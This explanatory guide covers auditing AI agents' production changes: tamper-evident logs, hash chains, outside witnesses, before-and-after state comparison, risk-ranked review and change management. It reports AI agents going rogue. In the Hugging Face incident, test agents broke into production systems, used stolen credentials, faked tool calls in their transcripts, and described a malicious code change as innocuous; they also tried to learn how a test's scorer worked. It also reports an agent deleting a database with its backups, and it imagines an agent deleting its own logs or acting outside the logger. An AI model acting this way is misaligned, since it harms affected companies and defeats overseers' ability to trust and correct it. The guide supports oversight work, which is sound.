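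No such record exists for what drove the model's choice, but the shop can test possible causes. If the harness saved everything the model received that night, the team can replay the decision on a test copy 20 times with the old comment in the file and 20 times without it. If the agent chooses 50 in 18 of the runs with the comment and 3 of the runs without it, the comment probably mattered, whatever the reason field contains. The team would need the same version of the model, and the result would show the agent's general tendency rather than prove what happened at 02:13. It would still give the team a good reason to delete the comment.

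## Detecting altered and missing records

These checks only work if the audit trail still contains what the software wrote that night. Suppose the daytime customers arrive and, with checkout's limit at 50, the database runs out of connections. By the time the colleague opens the audit trail, any of these might have happened:

- Someone on the team that maintains the agent has lowered the limit to 30, the highest that fits, and edited the action record so that the agent seems to have chosen 30 in the first place.
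- The agent, which can write to the harness's log folder, has deleted the log of its own repair while freeing up disk space.
- The agent restarted checkout through a script that contacted the production server directly, so the restart never reached a logger.

Cryptography can expose the edited record and may expose the deletion. It can't reveal the unrecorded restart.

### Why storage comes first

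Cryptography can show that a log has changed, but it can't recover the original records. The shop should therefore start by having its gateway send each record to a store that the agent has no credentials for. The store should accept new records and refuse changes to old ones. An agent that can rewrite the log may also be able to rewrite its fingerprints, because the usual methods for computing them are public and many need no secret.

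Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the records. One is a searchable database for everyday use, and the other is an append-only copy run by someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. Software compares the two hourly or daily. If a team member changes 50 to 30 in the database, the append-only copy still contains 50.

Brian Kuan's open-source package *halo-record* records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. According to Kuan's *Show HN* post on Hacker News, it runs inside the agent's own process, where it can record file writes and database reads that a proxy would miss. But if the agent can run shell commands under the same user account, it may also be able to access the log file, so the operator should copy each record to another machine as soon as the recorder writes it.

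Separate storage can't guarantee that new records are true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) assumes that an attacker eventually takes over the machine the agent runs on. The attacker can then feed the recorder false entries, so only the records from before the takeover remain trustworthy.

### Building a hash chain

In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash, or fingerprint, from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

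1. It writes the record in a fixed standard form, because an extra space or a different field order would change the fingerprint.
2. It attaches the previous record's fingerprint. The first record has no predecessor, so *halo-record* uses 64 zeros instead.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the combination and stores it with the record.

Most designs use the SHA-256 function, which is impractical to compute by hand. A toy rule with the same structure multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the record, and keeps the last three digits.

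| Record | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the file; the limit is 20 | 000 | 7 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 020 |
| 2. Set the limit to 50 | 020 | 7 × 20 + 50 = 190 | 190 |
| 3. Restart 3 copies of checkout | 190 | 7 × 190 + 3 = 1,333 | 333 |

The team member changes 50 to 30 in record 2. The colleague's software recomputes every fingerprint from the start. Record 1 still gives 020. Record 2 gives 7 × 20 + 30 = 170, but its stored fingerprint is 190, so the check fails. The software then uses 170 to compute record 3's fingerprint and gets 193 instead of 333, so record 3 fails too, although nobody changed it. If the team member had also replaced 190 with 170, record 2 would pass but record 3 would still fail.

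The toy rule is easy to defeat because a limit of 1,050 would also give the fingerprint 190. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

A check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the log. Sharif lists crashes and storage corruption as other causes, yet requires software to flag every mismatch as tampering. The developer of *waxseal*, another logging package, describes a production system that began including more fields in its fingerprints without recording which version of the format each record used. Every old record then failed the check. The shop can avoid this by storing a format version in each record.

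### Signatures and integrity levels

Anyone who knows the rule can compute the fingerprints in a hash chain, so the gateway also digitally signs each record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An agent without access to the private key can still recompute every fingerprint, but it can't produce valid signatures for altered records. In Sharif's format, each fingerprint also covers the previous record's signature, so removing or replacing a signature breaks the next link.

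However, the shop owns the gateway and its key. An employee who can use the key can change 50 to 30, recompute the chain and sign it again.

Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What happens if someone changes 50 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to verify entries | Nobody can detect the change |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprints link them | The storage rules should prevent it, but no fingerprint would reveal it |
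| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | Later links fail unless someone recomputes them |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | The signature fails unless the key holder signs again |

Among the approaches they surveyed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

The scale is a useful checklist, but it ranks techniques regardless of who controls them. A hash-chained file on an engineer's laptop is at level 2 and an append-only store run by an outside auditor is at level 1, though the shop would find the auditor's store much harder to falsify. Even level 3 doesn't require anyone outside the organization to hold a copy or fingerprint of the records.

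### How a witness exposes a rewritten chain

The documentation for *halo-record* warns that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", but it also claims that a chain held only by its operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. A Hacker News reader called derdi asked why the operator couldn't edit a record and re-seal the chain too. The objection is correct, because in the toy example every check passes after the team member replaces just 190 with 170 and 333 with 193.

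*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar mistake in claiming that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short. The documentation for *arcaeon ledger*, a smaller package, correctly warns that a chain still passes if someone removes its newest records. It passes because the earlier links don't depend on later records.

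The remedy is a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Suppose the witness stored "3 records, 333" before anyone changed the log:

| What the team member does | Result of checking the chain alone | What the witness's figures reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 50 to 30 and recomputes everything | Passes | The third fingerprint is 193, not 333 |
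| Deletes record 2 and recomputes the rest | Passes | There are 2 records, and the last fingerprint is 143 |
| Deletes record 3 | Passes | There are 2 records, and the last fingerprint is 190 |

The witness doesn't need to see the records. If the log has since grown to 500 records, the colleague can use the count of 3 to find the fingerprint to compare with 333.

A record can be altered without detection until the witness next stores a fingerprint. If the witness stores one every hour on the hour, the shop can rewrite the record of the 02:13 edit until 03:00 without contradicting a stored fingerprint. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period. A vendor could also stop sending fingerprints, but Kuan points out that its customer would notice a missed checkpoint.

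Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. Kuan plans to fund his project by hosting a witness, so he has a financial interest in this claim. Derdi argued that customers who receive each log entry promptly don't need a paid third party. That is true if they keep what they receive, and keeping one count and one fingerprint per hour takes little effort. A customer who joins later would still need someone else's copy of the earlier records.

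The shop could also use a timestamping service, which signs a fingerprint together with the current time. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the shop could send one fingerprint at the end of each session rather than one per record.

### Actions that never reached the logger

A witness can't reveal the restart that the script sent directly to the production server. The chain would contain two records, the witness would have stored "2 records, 190", and every check would pass. Together, a chain and a witness can show that nobody has altered or removed the records the witness counted, but not that the records are complete.

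Descriptions of these tools often blur the difference. *halo-record* has a command that compares the log with the witness's figures and gives a "completeness verdict", but the comparison can only establish that no counted record has disappeared. Bindschaedler and colleagues say more clearly that their system doesn't try to guarantee completeness.

The shop can find the missing restart in the production server's own log. It can list every logged change made with credentials the agent could use, and match each one to an action record by session ID, or by time and arguments if the server didn't receive the ID. If an action record has no matching entry in the server's log, the request may never have arrived, or someone may have invented the record.

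This comparison has limits. If the engineer and the agent share a token, the engineer may have made the unmatched restart. The server may not log reads, so a script that copied customer records could leave no trace in either log. If one administrator controls both logs, that person can delete the restart from both. A cloud provider's log is stronger evidence here because the shop can't rewrite the provider's copy, but anyone in a dispute with the provider would have to trust that copy.

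The shop can also help prevent missing records by blocking the agent's network access except through the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a gateway that runs in secure hardware. The hardware could prove to an outsider that the gateway is running a published, unmodified version of its software.

### Three designs compared

| Design | What it records | What it can prove, and to whom | Measured cost |
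|---|---|---|---|
| *halo-record* | An agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals | With a witness, that nobody changed or removed records before the last checkpoint, to anyone who trusts the witness | None published |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Each agent action, from the proposed call to its effects | The same for published groups of records, to anyone with the relevant record, its proof and access to a public blockchain | About 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging, plus blockchain fees |
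| Ojewale and colleagues | Training, evaluation, approval and deployment of a model, and metadata about requests to it | In the prototype, that the log still matches an earlier fingerprint, to anyone who kept one | None published |

The design from Ojewale and colleagues serves a different purpose from the other two. It could help the colleague find out whether the shop had switched models before the trouble began and who approved the switch, but it doesn't record the agent's tool calls. Ojewale and colleagues propose signatures and outside timestamps for stronger deployments, but their prototype has only the hash chain. They describe its overhead as modest but report no timings.

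*halo-record* is closer to what the shop needs, but it is very new. Version 0.1.1 dates from June 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for halo-record* (2026), and Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain, a ledger that no single company controls, as its witness. It groups events into epochs of, for example, 100. Within an epoch it hashes the events' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If M_t is the final fingerprint for epoch t, the software computes

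R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. It publishes R_t along with a pointer to the previous epoch. To prove that one event belongs to an epoch of 100, the shop needs to disclose only that event's record and seven fingerprints from the tree, so a customer can check one record without seeing the other 99.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, because in this design each event's fingerprint appears only in the next event. It also caught none of the "forks", in which an operator shows different histories to different people. With the published fingerprints, the software caught every attack.

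However, the test attackers changed or deleted events without recomputing what followed. An operator who rebuilt the whole chain and every tree would pass all the local checks, and only the published fingerprints would expose the change.

The added time is even lower than the 48 microseconds per event given in the paper's abstract, which is the total time to record an event. Plain logging already took 20 microseconds, so the protection added about 27. Closing an epoch and signing a blockchain transaction took roughly 30 milliseconds, once every 100 events. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Most of these results come from simulated workloads on one computer, but even a large timing error would be negligible next to the model's response time.

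Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices and a rate of one event per second, which would fill an epoch in 100 seconds. The checkout repair makes only 43 calls, too few to fill an epoch, so its records might not have a published fingerprint until the next incident. To avoid that delay, the shop would need to close the epoch at the end of every session.

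Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping service cheaper. A blockchain is useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party, though the researchers didn't test the alternatives. The colleague reviewing last night's repair needs only the hash chain and the separate write-once store, but the shop would need an outside witness to convince a customer whose payment failed.

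### Permanent logs and the deletion of personal data

The harder a log is to change, the harder it is to remove someone's personal data from it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some cases require a company to erase their data, while other laws may require the company to keep logs for a minimum period. If the company deletes an action record that contains a customer's name and address, the chain linking the records breaks just as it would if someone had tampered with it.

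The shop can avoid this by keeping the logs' text in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text without affecting the chain, and the witness only ever had a count and a fingerprint. But once the text is gone, the reviewer can't see which log lines the agent read before it raised the limit, unless someone else kept a copy. The error count and the new connection limit can stay readable in the chain, since neither identifies a customer.

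People can still guess short values, such as phone numbers, from their hashes. Sharif claims that content hashes can't be reversed, but also tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form". The shop can add a long random value to the text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text, so that nobody can then test guesses against the hash.

If the personal data is already in the chain, Sharif's method replaces the record with a marker that keeps the original fingerprint. In the toy example, record 2 would lose its content but keep its fingerprint, 190, so recomputing record 3 would still give 333 and match the witness's figure. The colleague could no longer recompute 190, so she would have to trust it. An employee could also use a false deletion request to hide an embarrassing edit, so the shop should add a new signed record for each deletion, naming the person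 who approved it. Sharif calls the method compatible with the GDPR but cites no court or regulator in support.

Agent Flight Recorder can instead encrypt each event's content, so that the shop can erase the content by destroying its key. But the software derives each event's key from an epoch key, so anyone with the epoch key can recreate a destroyed event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and call for destroying or replacing the epoch key material. By their formula, however, the software derives the epoch key from a master secret, so the shop would have to replace that secret too, after saving the keys for every event it wants to keep. Deletion would be much simpler if each event had an independent random key, though the shop would have to store more keys. The researchers do not settle whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, partly because the remaining metadata may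 still identify a person.

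## Reviewing what an agent changed

A log lists requests, and a single request can change several things or nothing. Even with a complete and unaltered audit trail, the colleague can't tell what the agent did to checkout until she compares the system before and after the repair. The result is the state difference, and much of her review consists of matching it to the action records.

### The review, step by step

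In the longer version of the repair, the agent made 43 calls. The colleague reviews them the next morning, before the daytime customers arrive.

1. She selects session checkout-0212 and collects its action records, along with those of any helper agents. Forty of the calls only read something. The others are a refused edit (a limit of 500), a successful edit (50) and a restart.
2. She gets the production server's own log for every identity the agent could have used. She asks for the hour from 01:45 to 02:45, because a script that the agent started could keep running after the session ended.
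3. She compares the configuration file and the running service at 02:00 with the same two things at 02:20. The limit in the file went from 20 to 50. All three copies of checkout have new start times and now use the limit of 50. They also wait 10 seconds for the payment provider to reply, where they used to wait 30.
4. She matches every change to an action record and every successful action to a change. The edit explains the new limit and the restart explains the start times, but no call in the session touched the payment setting. The file's history shows that another engineer had shortened the wait the previous afternoon and left the restart for later. The agent's restart put that edit into effect.
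5. She compares the changes with the task and the stated reason. Both actions belong to INC-4821, but the agent's sum ignored the three copies, so a limit of 50 is too high. Neither the task nor the reason mentions payments.
6. She decides what to keep, revert or escalate. She lowers the limit to 30, because going back to 20 would probably bring the timeouts back. She asks the other engineer whether the shorter payment wait was ready for customers, and asks the checkout team to find out what was holding the connections open.
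7. She records the review, including her name, the time, the records and states she compared, the unmatched item with its explanation, and each decision. Her own change to 30 gets an action record too.

She deliberately leaves the agent's explanation until step 5, both because stated reasons are unreliable and because reading it first could narrow her search. If she had started from a closing message such as "raised the connection limit and restarted checkout", she might have stopped after finding those two changes. Without step 7, nobody could later tell a reviewed session from one that nobody had opened.

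### What an unmatched item means

| Unmatched item | Possible explanations | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| A change with no action record | A person or scheduled job made it; a recorded action caused it indirectly; the agent used a route the logger missed; someone removed the record | The target system's log, for the identity and time |
| A successful action with no change | The system already had that value; something later overwrote it; the system accepted the request but never carried it out; the effect lies outside the comparison; the record is false | Later changes to the same setting, then the target system's log |

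A recorded action indirectly caused the change to the payment setting, so that mismatch had a harmless explanation. The colleague should still treat any change with no action record as the more urgent kind of mismatch until she finds the cause, because changes made by an agent working outside the logger would also have no record.

When a recorded action has no matching change, the agent's explanation of why the repair worked may be wrong. Suppose the action record lists a successful edit raising the connection limit to 50, but at 02:20 the file reads 20 because a deployment tool overwrote it with an older copy before the restart. If the errors stopped anyway, the higher limit can't be the reason. The restart may have stopped them by releasing stuck connections, in which case they could return in a day or two.

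A state difference also misses changes that were overwritten or undone between the two points in time. If the agent had set the limit to 5,000 and restarted checkout, then set the limit to 50 and restarted again, the comparison would still show only 20 and 50. The edit to 5,000 would appear as a successful action with no corresponding change.

A refused action should not correspond to any change. If the gateway refused the limit of 500 but the server still used it for a while, the shop's gateway has a serious fault.

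### Where the before and after states come from

Version control is the easiest source to use for anything kept in files. It stores each committed version and can list the differences line by line, and on GitHub a commit by Copilot's agent also links back to the session. But it doesn't track the running service. Comparing only the file at 02:00 and 02:20 would have missed the payment setting, which changed in the file the previous afternoon and in the service at 02:14.

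Many companies also describe their servers, networks and databases in files and have a tool create them. Before it changes anything, the tool compares the files with what exists and prints a plan of what it will create, change and delete. A reviewer can compare a saved plan with the actual state difference. A drift check compares the files with what exists when nobody intends a change. If the agent had raised the limit directly on the server, the drift check would report that the server and the files don't match. It would probably not report a new server that the agent had created but not described in the files.

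A database snapshot is a copy of all the data at one moment, so comparing two of them can reveal a change to any row. But two snapshots of a busy shop's database taken 20 minutes apart differ by every order, payment and address change in between, so the reviewer needs the database's log of writes to pick out the agent's changes. Many databases also get a snapshot only once a night, so the "before" copy may be hours old.

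Google Cloud's audit log can supply the earlier state without any preparation by the customer. Its `resourceOriginalState` field holds a resource's state before a change and appears only if the change succeeded. The field generally omits values recorded elsewhere in the entry, so the reviewer may have to combine it with the request and response fields. Those two fields can omit parameters that are too large or too sensitive, and they should never contain the contents of a user's file. If the connection limit were a setting on a Google Cloud database, one entry might show both 20 and 50, but if it were a line in an uploaded file, the reviewer would need the file's earlier version.

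The shop can avoid most of these problems for planned edits by having the gateway fetch and save the old value just before it forwards the change.

### What a state difference leaves out

Comparing the system before and after the agent's work does not show what the agent read. If its 40 diagnostic calls had pulled customers' names and addresses out of the logs, the system would look the same afterwards. The comparison also would not show an email sent through an outside service, or a customer who went to another shop after their payment failed during the restart.

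What an agent changed and what it accessed are separate questions. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software was clean. The company was still assessing whether the agents had affected any partner's or customer's data. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets. Investigators had to establish this from records of what the agents did, because copying a dataset doesn't change it.

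To review reads, the colleague can have software list the distinct files, tables and customers the session touched, rather than going through the 40 calls one at a time. She can then check the list for anything a checkout repair shouldn't need. This works only for systems that log reads.

### Reverting a change

Lowering the limit in the file takes one commit, and the history keeps the old value of 50. But the service won't use the new limit until it restarts or reloads, and another restart could cut off more customers. The colleague also has to revert only the agent's limit, because restoring an older version of the whole file might remove the other engineer's payment setting too.

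Restoring a database is riskier. If the colleague restored the 02:00 snapshot at 09:00, she would erase seven hours of orders. She would do better to reverse only the agent's changes, after checking that nobody had edited those rows since.

Some researchers build agents that can undo their own changes. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. If a repair leaves the service worse than before, the system undoes it before trying another. This would help with many failed repairs, but its value depends on how the system measures "worse". At two in the morning, checkout was healthier with a limit of 50 than with 20, so a system that checked the error rate would have kept the change.

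Other actions can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email, and at PocketOS the agent had deleted the backups together with the database. In such cases the company can only compensate, for example with a correction or a refund. It should therefore sort its tools in advance by whether their effects are reversible, reversible with effort or expense, or irreversible, and require approval before the agent uses a tool in the last group.

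Reading a secret also belongs in that last group. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents in a separate test found secret key material that earlier agents had left in an internal software store. They used it to regain administrator access, so deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have kept the later agents out. If the agent read the database password in the checkout configuration, the shop may need to change that password even if it reverts everything else.

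Reverting can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI's responders found a compromised server on 5 July, they took it offline and preserved its storage before starting a rebuilt one. The colleague should likewise save the current configuration and logs before she changes anything.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

Carefully reviewing 43 calls might take the colleague an hour, and the shop may not have time for many such reviews. The best evidence on this comes from code review, where one engineer reads another's proposed changes (pull requests) before they go live.

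He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

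The review figures changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled (3.1 / 1.5 ≈ 2.1), and the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase and a larger one than in the percentage. People reviewed more pull requests in total, about 211 compared with 89. But the median reviewer still wrote comments on only about three a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

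He and colleagues attribute only part of the higher output to AI. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, not 2.09. This makes little difference for review capacity, because somebody has to review the extra changes whatever caused them.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean that the automated reviewers did a decent job. It is weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because a company reverts only the mistakes it notices. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. For example, a connection limit that fails only under daytime traffic would not have counted as a problem overnight.

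Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These people were therefore already getting less review than others before such agents were in use.

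Reviewing an AI-written change may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Sampling and ranking by risk

If nobody can read everything, the shop has to choose what to read. A random sample gives an honest estimate of how often things go wrong, but it is a poor way to find rare disasters. Suppose agents take 17,600 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer reads 500 at random. Her chance of seeing even one of the 10 is about 25%:

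1 − (1 − 500/17,600)^10 ≈ 0.25

If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the 500 sampled actions, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 3/500, or 0.6%. That would still allow up to about 105 harmful actions.

Ranking by risk works better for finding disasters. The shop could have a person review every action that can't be undone, every change to payments or permissions, and every unmatched item from the state difference. Configuration changes could wait until the next morning, and ordinary reads could go into the random sample. In session checkout-0212, the colleague would closely review three calls and the payment setting.

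Reviewers don't necessarily give the most scrutiny to the changes that need it most. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers to the code would presumably need more.

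Mistakes in a ranking are also hard to notice, because nobody reads the items at the bottom. The shop should therefore draw part of its random sample from the low-risk group. If harmful actions keep turning up there, the ranking is wrong.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident is an extreme case of the same problem. The company's timeline, as quoted by Schneier on Security, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of them took place on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

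A person reading one action a minute would need about 293 hours to read all of the roughly 17,600 actions. Help Net Security's article on *halo-record* describes this as twelve straight days, which is about 37 eight-hour working days. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, but reviewing one cluster a minute would still take 105 hours.

The company had no complete log. During its response, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had been using and matched them with its own platform's logs. The 17,600 actions are therefore the ones it could recover, and nobody has published a figure for the rest.

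Hugging Face had AI agents build the timeline, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoy activity. It reports that this took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial AI services, but they blocked the logs because their safety filters didn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An organization that plans to use a model for reviews should test beforehand whether the model will process the logs most likely to trigger its safety filters.

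Investigators working at OpenAI had far more material. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work there by two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

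These records had several gaps:

- The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
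- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had held administrator access to the system behind it, so they could have edited or deleted entries. METR thinks this unlikely.

METR measured the second gap much as the colleague matches changes to actions. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

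Even with all this material, the investigators disagree about the motive. Hugging Face inferred from the recovered actions that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to obtain solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. I find METR's conclusion more convincing because many of the agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution, though it depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

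### How reliable a second model is

METR could not have finished its investigation in six days without AI, and the work used roughly $400,000 in usage credits. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and produced well over a thousand pages. METR reports that one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect that others remain.

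The results also depended heavily on the instructions. When METR had a model look for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, the figure was about 20% under a narrow reading of the question and around 50% under earlier, looser criteria that included some related behaviour. A search for faked tool calls missed some made by the agent that had started the message board.

Other errors came from sympathy with the agent under review. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change, which it described as innocuous. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the concern might be overstated because other agents had approved the change.

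OpenAI is more optimistic about using a second model to check risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a reviewer that stopped every action would catch all the dangerous ones.

False alarms determine how much work is left for people. Suppose a model checks the same 17,600 actions, 10 of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful actions and about 352 harmless ones. A person could read those 361 in about six hours, compared with 293 hours for all 17,600. But only one flag in 40 would be real, so she might start dismissing them. She would also never see the one harmful action the model missed.

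The shop can estimate how often the reviewing model misses mistakes by planting known ones in the sessions it reviews. If the shop plants 20 and the model catches 17, the model misses roughly 15%, though a test this small leaves wide uncertainty. The shop should also use a different model for review from the one that acted, and show it the state difference and the target system's log before the agent's explanation. Each finding should cite the action records behind it so a person can check it.

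### When nobody knows there is anything to review

All of this assumes that someone knows which session to open. The colleague had an incident number. OpenAI had several warnings and still took eleven days from the first recovered action to connect its agents with the break-in:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
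| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to an evaluation run. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | Responders found a server under an intruder's control and rebuilt it. Leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A new alert led to another investigation, at first with no apparent link to Hugging Face. |
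| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the incident as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Each alert had an explanation that seemed sufficient by itself, and nobody had put the existing records together.

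Matching records across two companies finally established the link. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its own investigation had identified them as stolen. The companies' logs shared no session ID, so a shared credential connected them instead.

Sometimes the delay is much longer. OpenAI learned only in August 2026 that a Medicare portal, a public health insurance site, had been accessed in June, between one and three months earlier. An organisation that kept its detailed logs for two weeks would by then have deleted those covering the access.

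The shop should therefore set its retention period by how long a problem could go unnoticed, not by how long a repair takes. It has to keep the saved states as well as the logs for that long. If the limit of 50 causes no trouble until a sale in November, the colleague will need the July transcript. She will also need a record of what the other services were using in July to check whether the agent's figure of 110 connections was right.

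## Who answers for automated changes to production

After her review, the colleague knows that the agent set checkout's connection limit too high, that the on-call engineer asked for the repair, and that the database engineer on duty approved the figure of 50. Somebody now has to answer for the change, which means explaining it, correcting it and dealing with whatever let it through. Companies had a procedure for this, called change management, before they had agents.

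### An ordinary change, step by step

Suppose a checkout engineer had proposed the higher limit on an ordinary Tuesday. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. She writes a change record, which names an owner and sets out the purpose, the risk and a rollback plan for returning to the old state.
2. Someone else approves it. A second person may spot a mistake that the author has stopped seeing, and a dishonest employee can't act alone.
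3. She releases the change in stages. She restarts one of the three copies of checkout with the new limit, watches it, and then restarts the others.
4. If the change fails, she follows the rollback plan, and the team later reviews what went wrong.

Her change record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | the checkout engineer |
| Purpose | stop requests timing out while they wait for a database connection |
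| Risk | three copies at 50 can open 150 connections, other services use up to 110, and the database accepts 200 |
| Rollback plan | set the limit back to 20 and restart the copies one at a time |

Anyone who fills in the risk line honestly will see that 260 connections exceed the limit of 200. Staged release is less likely to catch this mistake. With one copy at 50 and two still at 20, the total can't exceed 200, so the first stage looks fine however long it runs. The second copy raises the maximum to 230, but the database refuses connections only when customer traffic is heavy enough to use all 200. To see the problem, the engineer would have to run that stage through a busy period, which isn't possible at two in the morning.

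Google enforces part of this procedure in software. Google Cloud explained in February 2025 that its Binary Authorization for Borg system helps ensure that people have reviewed and approved production software before it runs. The system also alerts a service's owners when code or configuration falls short of the required standards. One purpose is to make it harder for a single employee, or someone using a single stolen account, to reach user data.

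### Why scripts fit these rules and agents often don't

Companies pre-approve routine changes, such as renewing a security certificate. They approve the procedure once, with limits, and each run then needs only a log entry. This works well for deployment scripts, because two people can review a script and their approval covers every later run of the same version.

Cloud providers built their interfaces around such scripts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab works for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's database when a coding agent deleted it. As Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains, a program that presented a valid token and requested an operation simply got it. That was safe enough as long as certain assumptions held:

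| Assumption | Deployment script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers saw the steps in advance | The steps are in the file they approved | The agent chooses its steps during the run |
| A credential does only the job it was issued for | The script uses the token its author gave it | The agent may find another token and use that |
| The caller knows which system it is changing | The author wrote "staging" or "production" into the script | The model infers this and can be wrong |
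| A failure stops the run | An error usually ends the script | The agent may look for another way |

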